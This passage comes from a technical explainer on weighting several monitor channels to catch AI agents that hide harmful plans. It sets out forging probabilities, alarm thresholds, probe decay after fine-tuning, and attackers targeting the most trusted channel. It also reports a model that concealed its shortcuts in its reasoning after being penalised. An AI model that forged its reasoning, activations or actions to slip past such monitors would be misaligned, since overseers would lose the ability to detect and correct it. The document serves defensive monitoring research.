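| Necessary actions | 60% | 1% | +4.09 | −0.91 | 5% |

The scores are log likelihood ratios from sessions in which nobody forged anything. The developer accepts false alarms on at most 2.5 percent of innocent sessions.

With these ordinary scores, the best threshold is about 1.1. The monitor raises the alarm when any two channels flag a session, or when the reasoning channel alone flags it, which gives a total of 1.3. A flag from the action channel alone gives 1.0, because the three channels that did not flag the session cancel most of its score. Raising the alarm for those sessions too would increase false alarms to 3.2 percent.

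To allow for forging, the developer changes each likelihood ratio R to (1 − ε)R + ε, as before, where ε is the forging probability. A single decision to hide a plan can remove signs of it from both the reasoning and the answers, so the developer treats them as one group. When both are quiet, their ratio rises from 0.107 to 0.4 × 0.107 + 0.6 = 0.643, and together they lower the score by 0.44 instead of 2.23. The 1/ε bound limits this reduction to at most 0.51. The other scores change much less; for instance, a flag from the action channel adds 4.04 instead of 4.09.

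A flag from the action channel alone now gives a total of 3.0, while a flag from the reasoning channel alone gives 0.7. The developer resets the threshold to 1.5. The monitor still raises the alarm when any two channels flag a session, but the only channel that can now trigger it alone is the action channel. The results are:

| Sessions | Alarms with ordinary weights | Alarms with new weights |
|---|---|---|
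| Innocent | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Guilty, nothing forged | 92% | 88% |
| Guilty, reasoning and answers forged | 40% | 62% |
| Guilty, reasoning, answers and activations forged | 7% | 60% |

The new weights catch far more forgers and cause fewer false alarms, but they miss slightly more guilty agents that don't hide anything. The developer could also let the reasoning and answers raise suspicion but never lower it. In this example, raising the threshold to 1.8 would then produce the same alarms.

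### Checking the threshold and the model

The false-alarm rates in the example are reliable only if the channels are independent and the developer knows how often each one flags innocent sessions. The developer should therefore test the whole rule on new innocent sessions. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a developer needs at least 59 independent innocent cases to be 95 percent confident that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5 percent. With fewer, even a threshold above every observed score could be too low. The same formula gives about 6,000 cases for a limit of 0.05 percent, the flag rate in Anthropic's trial.

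Having enough data may not help if the test cases differ from real use. In one of Gao's experiments, thresholds meant to allow 10 percent false alarms produced 19 to 20 percent. A probe there that generally ranked harmful runs well above harmless ones caught none of 38 harmful cases at the strictest setting. A developer should therefore measure detection at the threshold the monitor will use.

Extra caution also causes more false alarms. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable model. A retrained classifier later reduced these transfers by about 85 percent. Better detectors can therefore recover some of the usefulness lost to a cautious threshold.

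The developer also has to repeat the measurements after each update, because an update can accidentally weaken a channel. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, changed the models and tested the same probes again. Fine-tuning caused a large drop in accuracy in 43 to 54 percent of tests. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did so in only about 1 to 3 percent. An adjustment that needed no labelled examples repaired all 111 stale probes on which Duan tried it. This restores accuracy on cases where nobody is forging, so a repaired probe still needs a new forging test.

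### When the forging probabilities are wrong

The forging probabilities are partly guesses, so the developer should check how much the result depends on them. In the worked example, the estimate for reasoning and answers could be anywhere from about 5 to 95 percent without changing which sessions set off the alarm. Below about 5 percent, the ordinary rule would be better, so the developer only needs to know that forging these channels is not rare.

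The estimate for the action channel matters much more. Suppose a guilty agent forges the other three channels. This is how often the new rule catches it:

| Chance that the agent can also forge its actions | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 57% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 31% |

No choice of weights would fix this, because an agent that can forge all four channels looks the same as an innocent one. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's result, which suggested measuring the easiest channels most carefully, applies only to a score that still relies on them. Once a monitor gives those channels little weight, the developer should put most of the testing effort into the channel it now depends on.

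### Keeping a second score for ordinary failures

Many agent failures are simple mistakes. An agent that deletes the wrong folder has no reason to hide it, and its reasoning may be the best place to find the error. Discounting the reasoning channel makes the monitor worse at catching these mistakes. In the example, detection of guilty agents that don't forge fell from 92 to 88 percent.

The average session is a poor guide for setting the weights, because a missed scheming agent could do far more damage than a missed mistake. If forging were involved in only 2 percent of harmful sessions, the ordinary weights would be right for the average session, but they would not account for this difference in damage. Zanolini makes a similar distinction, recommending statistical methods for innocent errors and, for deliberate attacks, rules about which monitors can fail together.

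The developer can keep both scores, using the ordinary weights to find mistakes and the new weights to find agents that hide what they are doing. If either score could raise the same alarm, the monitor would catch 94 percent of guilty agents that don't forge and about 61 percent of those that forge everything except their actions. However, false alarms would rise to 3.2 percent, over the limit. To avoid this, the developer could reserve the urgent alarm for the score with the new weights and send sessions that only the ordinary score flags to a slower, cheaper review.

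### When the hardest channel becomes the target

Relying on one channel gives attackers a reason to concentrate on it. If a probe has most of the weight, for example, attackers will look for prompts that fool it. The estimated probability that a channel can be forged comes from tests in which attackers had limited resources, and real attackers may use more once that channel decides the outcome.

A second channel that is also hard to forge would help if an agent's ability to forge one were independent of its ability to forge the other. In that case, if 30 percent of agents could falsify the command log and 30 percent could falsify a network record of the same transfer, only 9 percent could falsify both. More monitors don't necessarily make an attack much harder. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) leaves open whether an attacker's effort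 grows with the number of monitors, and its results for up to three monitors level off instead of rising steadily.

Developers can also make a channel less reliable themselves. If they reward a model for clean probe readings during training, it may learn to produce them without behaving any better. Similarly, in the Gemini training run that Dragan and Popa describe, the model left more of its shortcuts unmentioned after a penalty accidentally reached its written reasoning. Using probe readings to choose which models to release could have a weaker version of the same effect. One precaution would be to keep at least one hard channel out of training and model selection, and use it only to check the others. Its readings would then be more likely to mean the same thing in the next model, although the developer would still have to test that.
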